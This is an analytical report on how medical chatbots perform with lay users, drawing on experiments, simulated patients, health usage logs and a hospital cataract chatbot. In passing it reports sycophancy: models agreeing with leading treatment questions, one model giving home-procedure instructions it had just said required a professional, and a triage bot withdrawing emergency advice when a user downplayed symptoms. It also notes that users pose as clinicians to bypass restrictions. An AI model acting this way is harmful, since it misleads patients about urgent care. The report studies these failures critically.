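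Two volunteers given the same written case of a brain bleed got opposite advice from GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme example of inconsistency, because both volunteers described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. But only the one told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is the most important fact in the case. Telling the other to lie down in a dark room was still wrong, since those three symptoms together can also mean meningitis. GPT-4o should at least have asked how the headache began.

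Models made other mistakes with the information they had. In two of the 30 conversations, a model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the volunteer supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a minor term in the volunteer's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave a volunteer in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

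The second loss happened when volunteers had to choose among the model's suggestions. A model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions that volunteers then wrote down. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have worked almost as well. Some volunteers had little besides the model's tone to guide them, and one explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

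Volunteers who leave out a decisive fact aren't necessarily careless. Patients in a clinic don't know which symptoms matter either, so doctors ask questions. If a chatbot doesn't ask, users have to do the hardest part of the interview themselves, working out which facts matter without the medical knowledge to do it well.

The conversations are public, and other researchers have begun to reuse them. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters judged how well the models communicated in the longest conversations from two of the ten cases, without knowing which model they were reading. Their scale was designed for video recordings and did not always fit. For example, when a model failed to reply, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other scored it as hostile. Long conversations are also unusual, so these ratings are weak evidence about typical ones.

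### Dividing the gap into steps

Raman and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate how much each difference between a benchmark and a conversation with a person contributes to the fall from 95% to 34%. They write the gap as a sum:

evaluation–deployment gap ≈ Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + …

The calculation starts with the model's score when given a doctor's complete case, then drops the benchmark's assumptions one at a time. Each Γ is the resulting change in the score.

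| What produces the answer | Relevant condition named | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Model, given the doctor's full case | 95% | |
| Model, given a single message in a volunteer's words | 83% | 12 points |
| Model, in a conversation of several turns | 64% | 19 points |
| Volunteer, after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

Task assumptions account for the first two losses, which total 31 points, and outcome assumptions account for the last 30. Raman and colleagues conclude that a better benchmark could close only about half the gap.

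The 19-point loss is surprising, because a longer conversation lets people add details they left out, but part of it may come from what they asked rather than from the number of turns. Several of Bean's volunteers asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and a model that answers such a question directly may never list the alternatives.

The order of the steps affects the size of each loss because a person can discard a correct suggestion only if the model has made one. Human choice therefore removes more points when the model is right more often. In the table, the models offered a relevant condition 64% of the time and volunteers ended with one 34% of the time, so volunteers kept about 53% of the correct suggestions (34 ÷ 64). If that share stayed the same when the model read the doctor's full case, human choice would cut the score from 95% to about 50%, a loss of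 45 points. Patients' wording and the several turns would account for only the remaining 16 points.

| Order of the steps | Loss from wording and turns | Loss from human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Human choice last, as Raman and colleagues have it | 31 points | 30 points |
| Human choice first, if 53% of correct suggestions survive | 16 points | 45 points |

Researchers can therefore attribute either half or nearly three-quarters of the gap to human choice from the same experiment, depending on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the individual contributions depend on this order, and offer the method as a rough way to rank assumptions. They add that the combined task loss is the same in either order, which is true if researchers swap only the two task steps, but not if they move human choice to the front.

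The last 30 points are also a residual, the loss left after subtracting those that the researchers could estimate. They include volunteers who missed the right condition in a long reply, saw it and didn't believe it, or believed it but listed only one other condition on the form. These problems need different remedies, such as clearer writing for the first and a better form for the last. The residual also includes any error in the earlier steps. In Bean's own count, a relevant condition appeared in an average of 68.6% of conversations, compared with 64% in the decomposition. Starting from the higher figure would raise the last loss to about 35 points.

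To test whether volunteers overlook the right condition or don't believe it, an experimenter could show them a fixed reply that includes it, vary how prominently it appears, and ask afterwards what they had read and whether they believed it. The final measure would still be an answer on a form. Raman and colleagues call the result with volunteers "deployment", but no volunteer was ill or went to a hospital.

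### Would a cheaper test have predicted the result?

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow, so Bean and colleagues also checked whether two cheaper methods would have given the same warning.

The researchers took 236 questions from the MedQA exam benchmark that mentioned the relevant conditions, and scored each model on the questions matched to each case. Three models and ten cases gave 30 pairs of exam and user scores. The exam score was higher than the users' score for dispositions in 26 of the 30 pairs, and higher than their score for naming conditions in all 30. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

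Exam scores were higher than users' scores, and the two were largely uncorrelated across topics, so a developer could not simply adjust for the difference. This is good evidence against treating a pass mark as a sign that a chatbot is ready for the public, but weaker evidence that exam scores carry no information. Some topics had few questions, with six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage, so one wrong answer could change a score by 10 percentage points or more. The test also compared topics more than models, and three models are too few to show whether one with a much higher exam score would serve its users better.

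For the second method, the researchers replaced the volunteers with simulated patients. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a case, and let it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the usual two questions. They ran each combination of chatbot and case ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, much better than real volunteers did. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and chatbot, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right disposition or all chose a wrong one, while real volunteers with the same case and chatbot disagreed.

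In a regression of people's scores on simulated patients' scores, a slope of 1 would mean that people scored 10 points higher on cases where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For dispositions, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+, all with wide margins of error, so the simulation only weakly predicted which cases people would find hard. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 respectively, so the simulation had no useful predictive value.

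### More realistic simulated patients

These simulated patients had a short, simple prompt, and later researchers have tried to make more realistic ones. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, started from 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. Their simulator separately controls the clinical facts and the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. It can therefore simulate the same brain bleed in a frightened patient who writes in fragments or in a calm one who plays down the symptoms.

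Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers then used five types of patient to test how four LLMs judged urgency, and clinicians graded 1,164 cases. The patient's communication style could significantly change the urgency a model assigned. This is useful to know before release, because a chatbot that works only for calm, articulate people will fail some of those who most need help.

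But a realism score doesn't measure whether a chatbot's results with simulated patients match its results with people, which is what Bean tested. A simulator of this kind also doesn't show what a person would conclude from the advice. In the terms used by Raman and colleagues, it can help with the task assumptions but not with the outcome assumptions.

Simulated conversations can also be too alike, even when each one is convincing. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared psychiatric patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. Real people can reach the same total with different symptoms. The simulated patients' symptoms varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people, and on most questionnaires the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. Larger models, reasoning and changes to the prompt did not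 remove the problem, but giving the simulator a real person's pattern of symptoms reduced it. The study covers psychiatric questionnaires, so the exact figures may not apply to headaches, but simulated patients in Bean's experiment also agreed with each other much more than people did.

Patient simulators are usually checked by having people review simulated consultations. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark based on general practice records, two senior physicians reviewed 32 of them. They judged whether each of the patient's messages agreed with the record, whether a real patient could plausibly have said it, and whether the patient stayed in character. The simulator did well on all three. However, such a review can't show whether the simulated patients vary as much as real ones, or whether a model that does well with them would do well with the public.

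Simulated patients are more convincing as a way to find faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test three triage chatbots already in service, with up to ten turns per conversation. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, but withdrew its advice after the simulated user played the symptom down without adding any new facts. The woman with the headache might do the same by writing that it's probably nothing and she doesn't want to make a fuss. A developer can fix this fault without knowing how often real patients would trigger it, though estimating that would require real conversations.

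### Newer models and better interfaces

All three models in Bean's experiment are now old, so the results can't establish how well people would do with a current chatbot. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using those models would benefit.

The experiment suggests where to expect improvement. Better medical knowledge could hardly have helped the models name conditions, since they were already right 95% of the time when given the full case. They had more room to improve on dispositions, which the old models got wrong nearly half the time even without a user, and a model that judges urgency well would give people better advice. A model that asks good questions, as GPT-5.5 Instant seems to do more often than its predecessors, could recover much of what volunteers left out. It is harder to guess whether people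 would then pick the right suggestion from the reply.

*SymptomAI* (2026) provides the best evidence so far that asking questions helps chatbots diagnose people who have symptoms of their own. The researchers randomised 13,917 people among five chatbots through the Fitbit app. Some chatbots conducted a full interview about the symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis. They were substantially more accurate than the baseline, which let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. A panel of clinicians also examined 517 conversations with people who later reported a diagnosis from their own clinician. The odds that the chatbot's list of diagnoses was correct were 2.56 times the odds for independent clinicians who read the same conversation.

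That result supports the view that volunteers in the earlier experiment lost a lot of information at the start. But *SymptomAI* scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not the conclusions that users drew from them, so it did not measure the second loss. Only 1,228 people, about 9% of the total, reported a clinician's diagnosis that could be compared with the chatbot's. They may have been sicker than the rest, or had problems that were easier to diagnose. The clinicians were also at a disadvantage because they could not ask questions in the conversations they worked from.

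A trial in Lahore is testing whether instructions to the chatbot can reduce both losses. It began in July 2026, with a planned enrolment of 220 people, according to Tundra Space's registry listing, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*. One group works through written cases with a standard GPT-4o chat. The other uses a version instructed to ask clarifying questions first, and then list the possible conditions, the approximate likelihood of each and a recommended next step. The likelihoods might help people choose among the suggestions, which Bean's volunteers could barely do.

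Because the new version changes both the questions and the format of the answer, a good result won't show which change was responsible. Both groups also have a chatbot, so the trial can't establish whether the new version beats an ordinary search. Volunteers may also search the web, but the researchers turn off the AI summaries in search results. This keeps other AI answers out of the comparison but makes it less like searching in 2026. Bean's comparison group took part when few people saw such summaries, and a group told to use whatever it liked today would probably read AI answers too.

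A much larger experiment in China did include a search group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a completed trial with 6,360 people and 48 short cases, but gives no results. Each person read one case, named up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then used either a search engine or one of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and answered again. Asking twice improves on Bean's design because it can show how many people switched from a wrong answer to a right one after using the chatbot, and how many switched from right to wrong. A final score alone can't show either number. Using 48 cases instead of ten also makes the result depend less on the details of a few cases.

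The exclusion rules could distort the comparison, however. The researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group and under six minutes in the chatbot group. The higher limit is understandable because using a chatbot takes longer, but if hasty people do worse and the limit removes more of them from the chatbot group, that group will look better than it should. An analysis that includes people regardless of speed would show how much the rule affects the results.

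## What logs of general-purpose chatbots show about health questions

Usage logs, the stored records of real conversations, contain what people type about their own health, whereas volunteers in an experiment describe an illness that someone else wrote for them. Researchers can use logs to check the assumptions behind a benchmark, such as whether patients' messages include the facts a doctor would want.

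Most studies of health logs follow the same steps. Researchers obtain conversations, filter out those that aren't about health, and sort the rest using a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories such as symptoms, treatment or insurance. An LLM usually does the sorting because there are too many conversations for people to read, and clinicians or other trained people label a small sample to check its work. The researchers then count the conversations in each category. Choices at each step can change the results considerably.

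### Building HealthChat-11K

*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces HealthChat-11K, a public dataset of 11,000 health conversations containing 25,000 user messages. The conversations come from two collections of about a million each. WildChat-1M comes from a service that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats recorded. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out and compare models.

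| Step | Conversations left (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Two public collections | 2,000,000 |
| Drop non-English and toxic conversations, then use an LLM to drop non-health, academic, fictional and sexual ones | 37,000 |
| Run a second LLM filter, with examples of what to reject | 16,000 |
| Drop duplicates, and unwanted conversations found by hand or by their similarity to known ones | 13,500 |
| Drop conversations in which more than half the user's messages are off-topic | 11,000 |

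One of the researchers, who has expertise in public health, checked the filter on 300 conversations and agreed with about 85% of its decisions to keep a conversation. This figure doesn't show how many health conversations the filter wrongly discarded.

Two clinicians helped design the taxonomy. Each conversation gets one of 21 specialties, such as cardiology or mental health, and each message gets one or more codes for what the user is doing. The codes fall into four groups: giving context, asking for medical information, managing the conversation (such as asking what the chatbot meant) and going off-topic. For example, a message that lists dizziness and a runny nose and asks what is wrong gets one code for describing symptoms and another for asking about their cause.

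Three people labelled a sample to check the LLM's coding. The researchers compared the labels using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a labeller adds a wrong code or misses a right one. The LLM averaged 0.78 against each person, compared with 0.77 between people, so it was about as consistent as a human labeller. Small differences between categories still mean little, because the codes leave room for judgement.

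### Missing facts, leading questions and emotion

Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, most often about treatments and lifestyle. General health, mental health and diet were the most common specialties. In mental health conversations, users often described their symptoms first and wanted help working out what the problem was.

Many users left out facts that mattered. One asked how to lower a blood test result, and only later mentioned that a clinician had called the result genetic and said nothing could be done about it. Others asked for a diagnosis and then added more test results. Paruchuri and colleagues give examples like these but no overall rate, which can't really be calculated from logs because a missing fact shows up only if the user mentions it later. Bean and colleagues could count incomplete first messages because they had written the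 full case themselves.

Leading questions are easier to count because they can be identified from the message alone. For example, a user might ask whether a particular drug will work for a condition instead of asking which drug would be best. These questions are a concern because language models tend to agree with the user (sycophancy). About 23% of messages asking for a treatment recommendation were leading questions, and about a third of the conversations that included such a request contained a leading question.

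Many leading questions are harmless, since the suggested drug may be the right one, so two clinicians reviewed 75 of them. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other said the same of 28, but they agreed on only 18. The share of inappropriate suggestions is 24% if both clinicians must object and 48% if one objection is enough. Some of the questions were clearly worrying. One parent wanted to carry out a procedure on a child at home, and the model replied that only a professional should do it but then gave instructions.

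Emotional messages were rare. About 1.2% of conversations contained a positive reaction, such as relief at an answer, and 2.0% contained disagreement or a negative reaction. These figures count only feelings that users expressed in the chat, so they miss people who wrote calmly about something distressing. After an emotional message, the conversation usually ended with the chatbot's next reply, except that users who disagreed once were about as likely to disagree again as to leave. When a distressed person stops writing, the log doesn't show whether the reply helped or the person gave up.

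### Half a million Copilot conversations

In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose chatbot, from January 2026. The sample included users worldwide but excluded business and school accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, and about 45% were in English. Clinicians at Microsoft had drawn up a taxonomy of 12 purposes, but the researchers did not analyse the two leftover categories.

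| Purpose of the conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| General health information | 40.7% |
| Research and academic work | 11.6% |
| Symptoms, health worries and test results | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | 9.8% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9.0% |
| A condition and its care | 8.0% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | 3.1% |
| Insurance and benefits | 2.7% |
| Health apps and devices | 0.4% |

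Symptoms and conditions together account for 18.9% of conversations, hence Microsoft's statement that nearly one in five are about personal symptoms or conditions. The true share is probably higher, because the classifier puts unclear cases under general information. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may have just started taking it. The most common topic under general information was how particular treatments work.

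Use also differed by device. *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah), Microsoft's shorter account of the study, reports that people asked about symptoms and conditions at twice the rate on phones as on desktop computers. Academic and research questions were three times as common on desktops. A developer who tested only the desktop version with office staff would therefore see too few of the riskiest questions.

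Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing also took up a larger share at night. Emotional wellbeing rose from 3.4% of health conversations with Copilot in the morning and daytime to 5.2% at night. A share can rise just because other uses fall. Academic work and paperwork make up about 21% of the total, so if both disappeared at night, every other share would grow by about 27%, and emotional wellbeing would go from 3.4% to 4.3%. The observed rise is twice as large, so a drop in those two uses probably doesn't explain all of it. People outside Microsoft would need hourly counts to check this.

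### OpenAI's counts and the meaning of "health"

OpenAI's figures cover many more people but come with less explanation. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published in January, states that healthcare accounts for more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide, and that over 40 million people ask about it every day. Each week, it says, one in four of the product's 800 million regular users does so, or about 200 million people. In the same month, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 230 million a week for questions about health and wellness. That figure may be higher because it includes wellness. By July OpenAI's figure was more than 300 million, but without a fixed definition it's hard to tell how much of that increase is growth.

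OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. It presents this as a sign that people need help when clinics are closed. But 62.5% of the day falls outside those hours, or 73% of the week if weekends also count as closed, so questions spread evenly around the clock would give about the same result. Because people sleep for part of that time, seven in ten may still reflect heavy use in the evening. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare the timing of health conversations with that of all other conversations.

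Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studied 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an independent panel of American adults who agreed to share them for a year, ending in June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations overall, and of about one in eight at 5 and 6 in the morning. Health questions therefore make up a modestly larger share of ChatGPT's use before clinics open.

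In the same panel, the health share of conversations rose from 10.2% to 22% when a classifier checked every conversation and counted any that touched on health, including emotional support. Emotional support made up a fifth of those conversations. Without it the share would still be nearly 18%, so most of the increase comes from counting health questions in conversations mainly about something else. People also raised health matters this way in early tests of OpenAI's health feature, such as mentioning a food allergy while planning meals. A filter based only on a conversation's main subject would miss a dangerous answer about that allergy.

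### Real questions and benchmark questions

The average message in HealthChat-11K is 22 tokens long, or about 17 English words. That leaves little room for the medical history, examination findings and test results that an exam question supplies.

In HealthChat-11K, 56% of conversations have a single user message, 28% have two or three, and 16% have four or more. A benchmark with one question and one answer therefore has the same format as most of these conversations, although its questions are much more complete. If the woman with the headache sends only one message, a chatbot that asks questions before advising leaves her with no advice. It would be safer to tell her when to call an ambulance and then ask how the pain began. Some of the single-message conversations might have continued if the model had asked a question, so the share that end after one message could be lower than 56% for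 a chatbot that does.

Exam questions mostly ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, but Copilot's users also wanted help with forms and insurance, and 43% of the conversations about finding and arranging care were about locating a nearby clinic or doctor. Locating one requires an up-to-date directory more than medical knowledge. Exam questions also give a model little chance to be sycophantic, because they don't come from someone hoping for a particular answer, such as that a supplement they like works.

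A developer could weight a benchmark by these shares so that its average reflected what people ask. That would help measure ordinary quality, but it would be a poor way to judge safety, because questions about emergencies such as brain bleeds are so rare that they would barely affect the score.

### Who is missing and who appears too often

These logs include only people who use chatbots. KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* summarises a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026 in which 49% of American adults said they had used one. People under 50 were more likely to have used one than older people, who tend to have more illness and take more medicines. In a survey by KFF, a health policy organisation, 29% of respondents said they used AI for health information at least once a month.

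The public collections are even narrower, because their users had found a site for trying out AI models and are probably younger and more technical than average. HealthChat-11K keeps about half a percent of the original two million conversations, whereas a tenth of the conversations in the Rutgers panel are mainly about health. Strict filters and the removal of non-English conversations explain part of that difference, but people who come to test a model probably also ask less about their health. Some people who ask health questions aren't patients. Paruchuri and colleagues note that users sometimes pretend to be clinicians to get past a model's restrictions, and that a student's question can look the same as a patient's.

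Researchers can reach other groups by asking people to donate their chat histories. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. The users donated 202,590 conversations, 15,555 of them about health. The sample is still far from typical, with only 36 people aged 36 or over in India and 21 in Pakistan.

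Another way to deal with an unusual sample is to repeat the analysis on a different one. *SymptomAI* recruited its main participants through the Fitbit app, but also analysed 1,509 conversations from a general panel of Americans and got similar results.

Heavy users can also distort the counts. The 15,555 health conversations came from 754 people, an average of about 21 each. In Brazil, 107 people supplied at least 60% of them. Emotional wellbeing made up 17.2% of Brazilian health conversations but only 1.8% of Nigerian ones, under a taxonomy from the Copilot study. This gap may reflect a real difference between the countries, but a few Brazilians who wrote about their feelings every day could also produce much of it. Counting both the people who ever raised a subject and the conversations about it would help separate the two explanations.

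The person typing may not be the patient. About one in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that 11% of women's health conversations in Nigeria were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The gap was smaller in Pakistan and Brazil, and there was none in India. In the Rutgers University panel, mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. A researcher who assumes that the user is the patient could record a baby's fever as a 30-year-old woman's. Carers may also not know how the patient feels, so their description is more likely to be incomplete.

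### What companies release, and where the log ends

Companies decide which counts to publish. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* presents its figures alongside proposals for regulation and stories of people whom ChatGPT helped. One is about a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost her vision. ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke, and the mother went to hospital and largely recovered. The story may well be accurate, but it can't show how often ChatGPT misses such a case. The paper also counts nearly 600,000 health messages a week from areas of the United States far from a hospital, but this figure measures demand and would be just as large if the answers were bad.

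Even a complete log doesn't record what users do after they stop typing. If ChatGPT tells the woman with the headache to call an ambulance and she doesn't write again, she may have called one, fallen asleep or dismissed the advice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say they can't tell whether users later sought care or made better decisions. Some users leave a rating or come back to report what happened, but most do neither.

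In a Pew Research Center survey, nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health said they find the information helpful (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). But people usually can't tell whether the advice was correct; Bean's volunteers, for example, were keen to recommend chatbots that had not helped them.

### Privacy and the detail it costs

Health conversations are among the most private things people write, so researchers have to limit what they collect and who can read it. Each limit removes some of the detail an evaluator would want.

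Asking for consent changes who takes part and may change what they write. WildChat's users agreed to the recording before they typed anything, and Paruchuri and colleagues think people hold back when they know their chats will become public. People who donated old chat histories wrote most of their messages before they heard of the study, so they had no such reason to hold back in those messages. But someone with an embarrassing history may refuse to donate it, and the researchers can't tell what is missing.

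De-identification means removing details that could show who someone is. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a program on each participant's computer to remove names, email addresses and similar details before anything was uploaded. This protects people better than cleaning the data after it arrives, though a rare disease and a job title together might still identify someone. Removing more details can also make the conversations harder to assess. In the examples that Paruchuri and colleagues published, placeholders replace the names of drugs and conditions, so a reader can't judge whether the drug suited the condition.

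Microsoft went further by not letting researchers read the conversations. Software first removed names, addresses, phone numbers and financial details. An LLM then wrote a short English summary of each conversation, and the researchers grouped the summaries by topic. If the woman wrote that a terrible headache had hit her within a minute and asked whether it could be stress, the LLM might summarize this as a user asking whether stress can cause a severe headache. That summary is accurate enough for counting questions about headaches, but it omits how quickly the pain came on. An evaluator who had only the summary couldn't tell whether the woman or the LLM had left that out.

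Summaries also make the sorting harder to check. Clinical scientists at Microsoft labelled a sample of conversations that people were allowed to read. These may differ from the conversations in the study. The paper reports that the scientists agreed with the classifier but doesn't give a rate. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who could read the conversations donated to their study, report that one of them agreed with their classifier on 82 of 100 messages. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as general information and questions about a specific condition.

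Privacy rules can also separate a person's conversations from each other. The Copilot researchers sampled individual conversations and did not try to follow users across them. If someone mentions a stomach ulcer in March and asks for a fasting plan in June, the plan looks harmless to anyone who sees only the June conversation. Donated histories keep the two conversations together, so they are more useful for judging safety, but a leak would also do more harm.

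## Uptake and clinicians' checks in a hospital chatbot

Evaluators need a list of the people who could have used a chatbot and a qualified person's verdict on each answer, which logs of ChatGPT and Copilot lack. CataractBot's records contain both because staff at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore signed up each user and then had to judge each answer. Staff gave a verdict on 93% of answers, whereas clinicians rated only 1.6% of interactions in the record system that Unell and colleagues studied.

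The main study ran for 24 weeks, from December 2023 to May 2024, and Sachdeva and colleagues reported it in September 2024. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) corrected and extended some of the figures in a journal version, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot*. The bot ran on GPT-4, so its error rate is a poor guide to current models. But evaluators of newer chatbots of this kind will still have to decide how to count users and what a doctor's approval means.

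### The path of a question

Patients and their attendants (the relatives or friends looking after them) can type a question, record a voice message or tap one of three questions that the LLM suggests. The software classifies each message as medical, logistical or small talk, and answers medical and logistical messages from the hospital's knowledge base. The operating doctor checks the medical answers, and a patient coordinator, who schedules operations, checks the logistical ones, such as those about insurance or appointments.

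The checker can reply yes or no, or pass the answer to the other kind of checker. The software brings in a second checker after three hours and reminds both after six. It also lists overdue answers for them at 8am, noon and 4pm.

A doctor can write a correction in a few words of shorthand, which is then merged into the answer sent to the patient. This saves time, but nobody checks the final wording before it is sent. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 merged answers and found that all incorporated the correction properly, though this result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

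The senior surgeon in charge of the knowledge base accepted 205 of the 290 answers reviewed, but first edited about half of those 205, usually to add information.

Checkers forwarded 112 answers, mostly from doctors to coordinators. The researchers reviewed 60 of these and found that the software had classified them all correctly. Doctors had forwarded simple medical questions, such as what counts as a light meal before surgery. Coordinators may therefore have approved some of the answers classified as medical.

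### Who used the bot, and how much

Coordinators enrolled 550 people, of whom 318 (57.8%) sent at least one message. The 1,992 messages average 6.3 per active user or 3.6 per person enrolled. A hospital planning how much checking its staff will have to do needs the second figure, because it knows how many people it will enrol but not how many of them will send messages.

The 57.8% figure understates uptake in one way, because patients usually enrolled with an attendant and one person can ask for both. Neither person used the bot in 86 of the about 275 pairs (550 people), so someone asked a question in roughly 69% of pairs. But the 57.8% figure may also overstate uptake, because coordinators told people to send a trial question when they enrolled, and anyone who did so and never wrote again still counts as a user. The share of people who wrote after leaving the hospital would be a better measure.

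The number of messages is also a poor measure of how useful people found the bot. About 37% of messages were taps on suggested questions, and another 10% were small talk. A few people also asked far more than the rest, with users averaging 4.1 medical questions and a standard deviation of 5.6. The bot sent reminders at 4pm on five days around the operation, and questions were most frequent between 3pm and 6pm, so a hospital that sent no reminders might see less use.

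Some of the heaviest use came from people the bot could not help. Many wrote the day before surgery to ask when to come in, but the bot had no access to the schedule and replied "I don't know". One attendant asked this and then tapped nine suggested questions, including one about the hospital's phone number. Those ten messages raise the average number of messages per user.

The log doesn't show why 232 people never wrote. They may have had no questions, asked a doctor in person, or not understood how the bot worked. Sachdeva and colleagues mention that coordinators' explanations varied and that some recorded phone numbers may have been wrong. They found no significant demographic differences between users and non-users, but more than a third of users had not stated their education. The researchers would have learned more by phoning a sample of the 232. The figures exclude people who refused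 to enrol, spoke none of the bot's five languages or had a surgeon outside the study.

The results also mainly describe people who write in English, which 84% of users chose. The bot replied "I don't know" to 13% of all questions, but to 19% of those in Indian languages and 27% of those sent by voice. In interviews for the first pilot, reported in *CataractBot*, people had praised the voice and language options for helping users with little education. In the larger study, only 94 of the 1,992 messages were sent by voice.

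### Approved, rejected and unanswered

Leaving out small talk, the bot gave 1,797 answers that needed a check. The journal version separates real answers from "I don't know" replies:

| Type of answer | Total | Approved | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, real answer | 1,150 | 1,033 | 112 | 5 |
| Medical, "I don't know" | 118 | 32 | 83 | 3 |
| Logistical, real answer | 406 | 266 | 62 | 78 |
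| Logistical, "I don't know" | 123 | 16 | 62 | 45 |
| All | 1,797 | 1,347 | 319 | 131 |

The approval rate depends on how an evaluator treats the 131 answers without a verdict.

| Treatment of answers without a verdict | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as not approved | 75.0% |
| Leave them out | 80.9% |
| Count them as approved | 82.2% |

The highest figure is the hardest to defend because staff did not skip answers at random. Of the 131 skipped answers, 123 were logistical, and staff most often skipped questions from the day before surgery. Many of these were repeats or concerned one patient's schedule. Corrections to those answers could not enter the knowledge base, so they would not have saved staff work later. If staff had approved the skipped answers as often as they approved checked answers of the same type, the overall rate would have been about 79%.

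Sachdeva and colleagues report that staff approved 84.52% of medical answers and 69.46% of logistical ones, excluding answers without a verdict. Counting those as not approved hardly changes the medical figure, which becomes 84.0%, but lowers the logistical figure to 53.3%.

Staff rejected 319 answers but corrected only 301 of them. In the other 18 cases, the bot told the user that its answer was wrong and that a correction was coming, but nobody sent one. An approval rate would not show this failure.

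The mean wait for a verdict was 160 minutes, but many people probably waited longer. About 52% of medical answers and 69% of logistical ones went to a second checker, which happens only after three hours. If these figures cover the same answers as the mean, more than half of users waited over three hours, and many very quick verdicts brought the mean down. Someone who asks on the evening before surgery whether to take a blood pressure tablet may have to decide before the answer has been checked. These delays occurred although seven staff had only about 75 answers a week to check between them.

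### What an approval measures

An approval means one staff member considered the answer both accurate and complete, so a rejected answer may have been dangerous or may only have left something out.

Nearly half of the rejected answers (145 of 319) were "I don't know" replies. These are unhelpful but much safer than a guess, and a bot that guessed more often might get a higher approval rate. Excluding these replies, staff approved 88% of the answers they checked, and 90% of the medical ones.

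Staff also approved 48 "I don't know" replies as accurate and complete, a quarter of those they checked. Some of these users may have sent a fragment that nobody could have answered, so staff could reasonably have approved the reply. In other cases, staff may have tapped yes without reading. Either way, a green tick is of little use to a patient when the reply contains no answer.

About two-thirds of the corrections to medical answers added information, and only 7.8% fixed a factual error, which is about 15 answers out of 1,268. Many of these factual corrections expressed the doctor's own preference. Some other corrections were questions to the user, such as a request for a patient number. When the user supplied it, the bot could not follow the exchange and replied "I don't know" again.

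Doctors disagreed about how soon after surgery patients could wash their hair and head. One doctor approved the bot's advice to wait 10 days, but another rejected it and wrote that two weeks would be ideal. The senior surgeon added the second answer to the knowledge base without removing the first. The bot then told some patients 10 days, others two weeks and others 10 to 14 days, and doctors kept correcting it to match their own preferences. No single answer could have satisfied both doctors, so even a perfect bot would have had some answers rejected. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate part of the knowledge base. This would raise approval rates and give each patient consistent advice, but it would not establish how long patients need to wait.

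Most answers had only one rater, so the study can't show how often doctors disagreed. Other research suggests that disagreement is common. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* reports poor agreement among primary care physicians who rated replies to patients. Yang and Ko, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated health answers. The panels generally had five or fewer members, and the criteria varied between studies.

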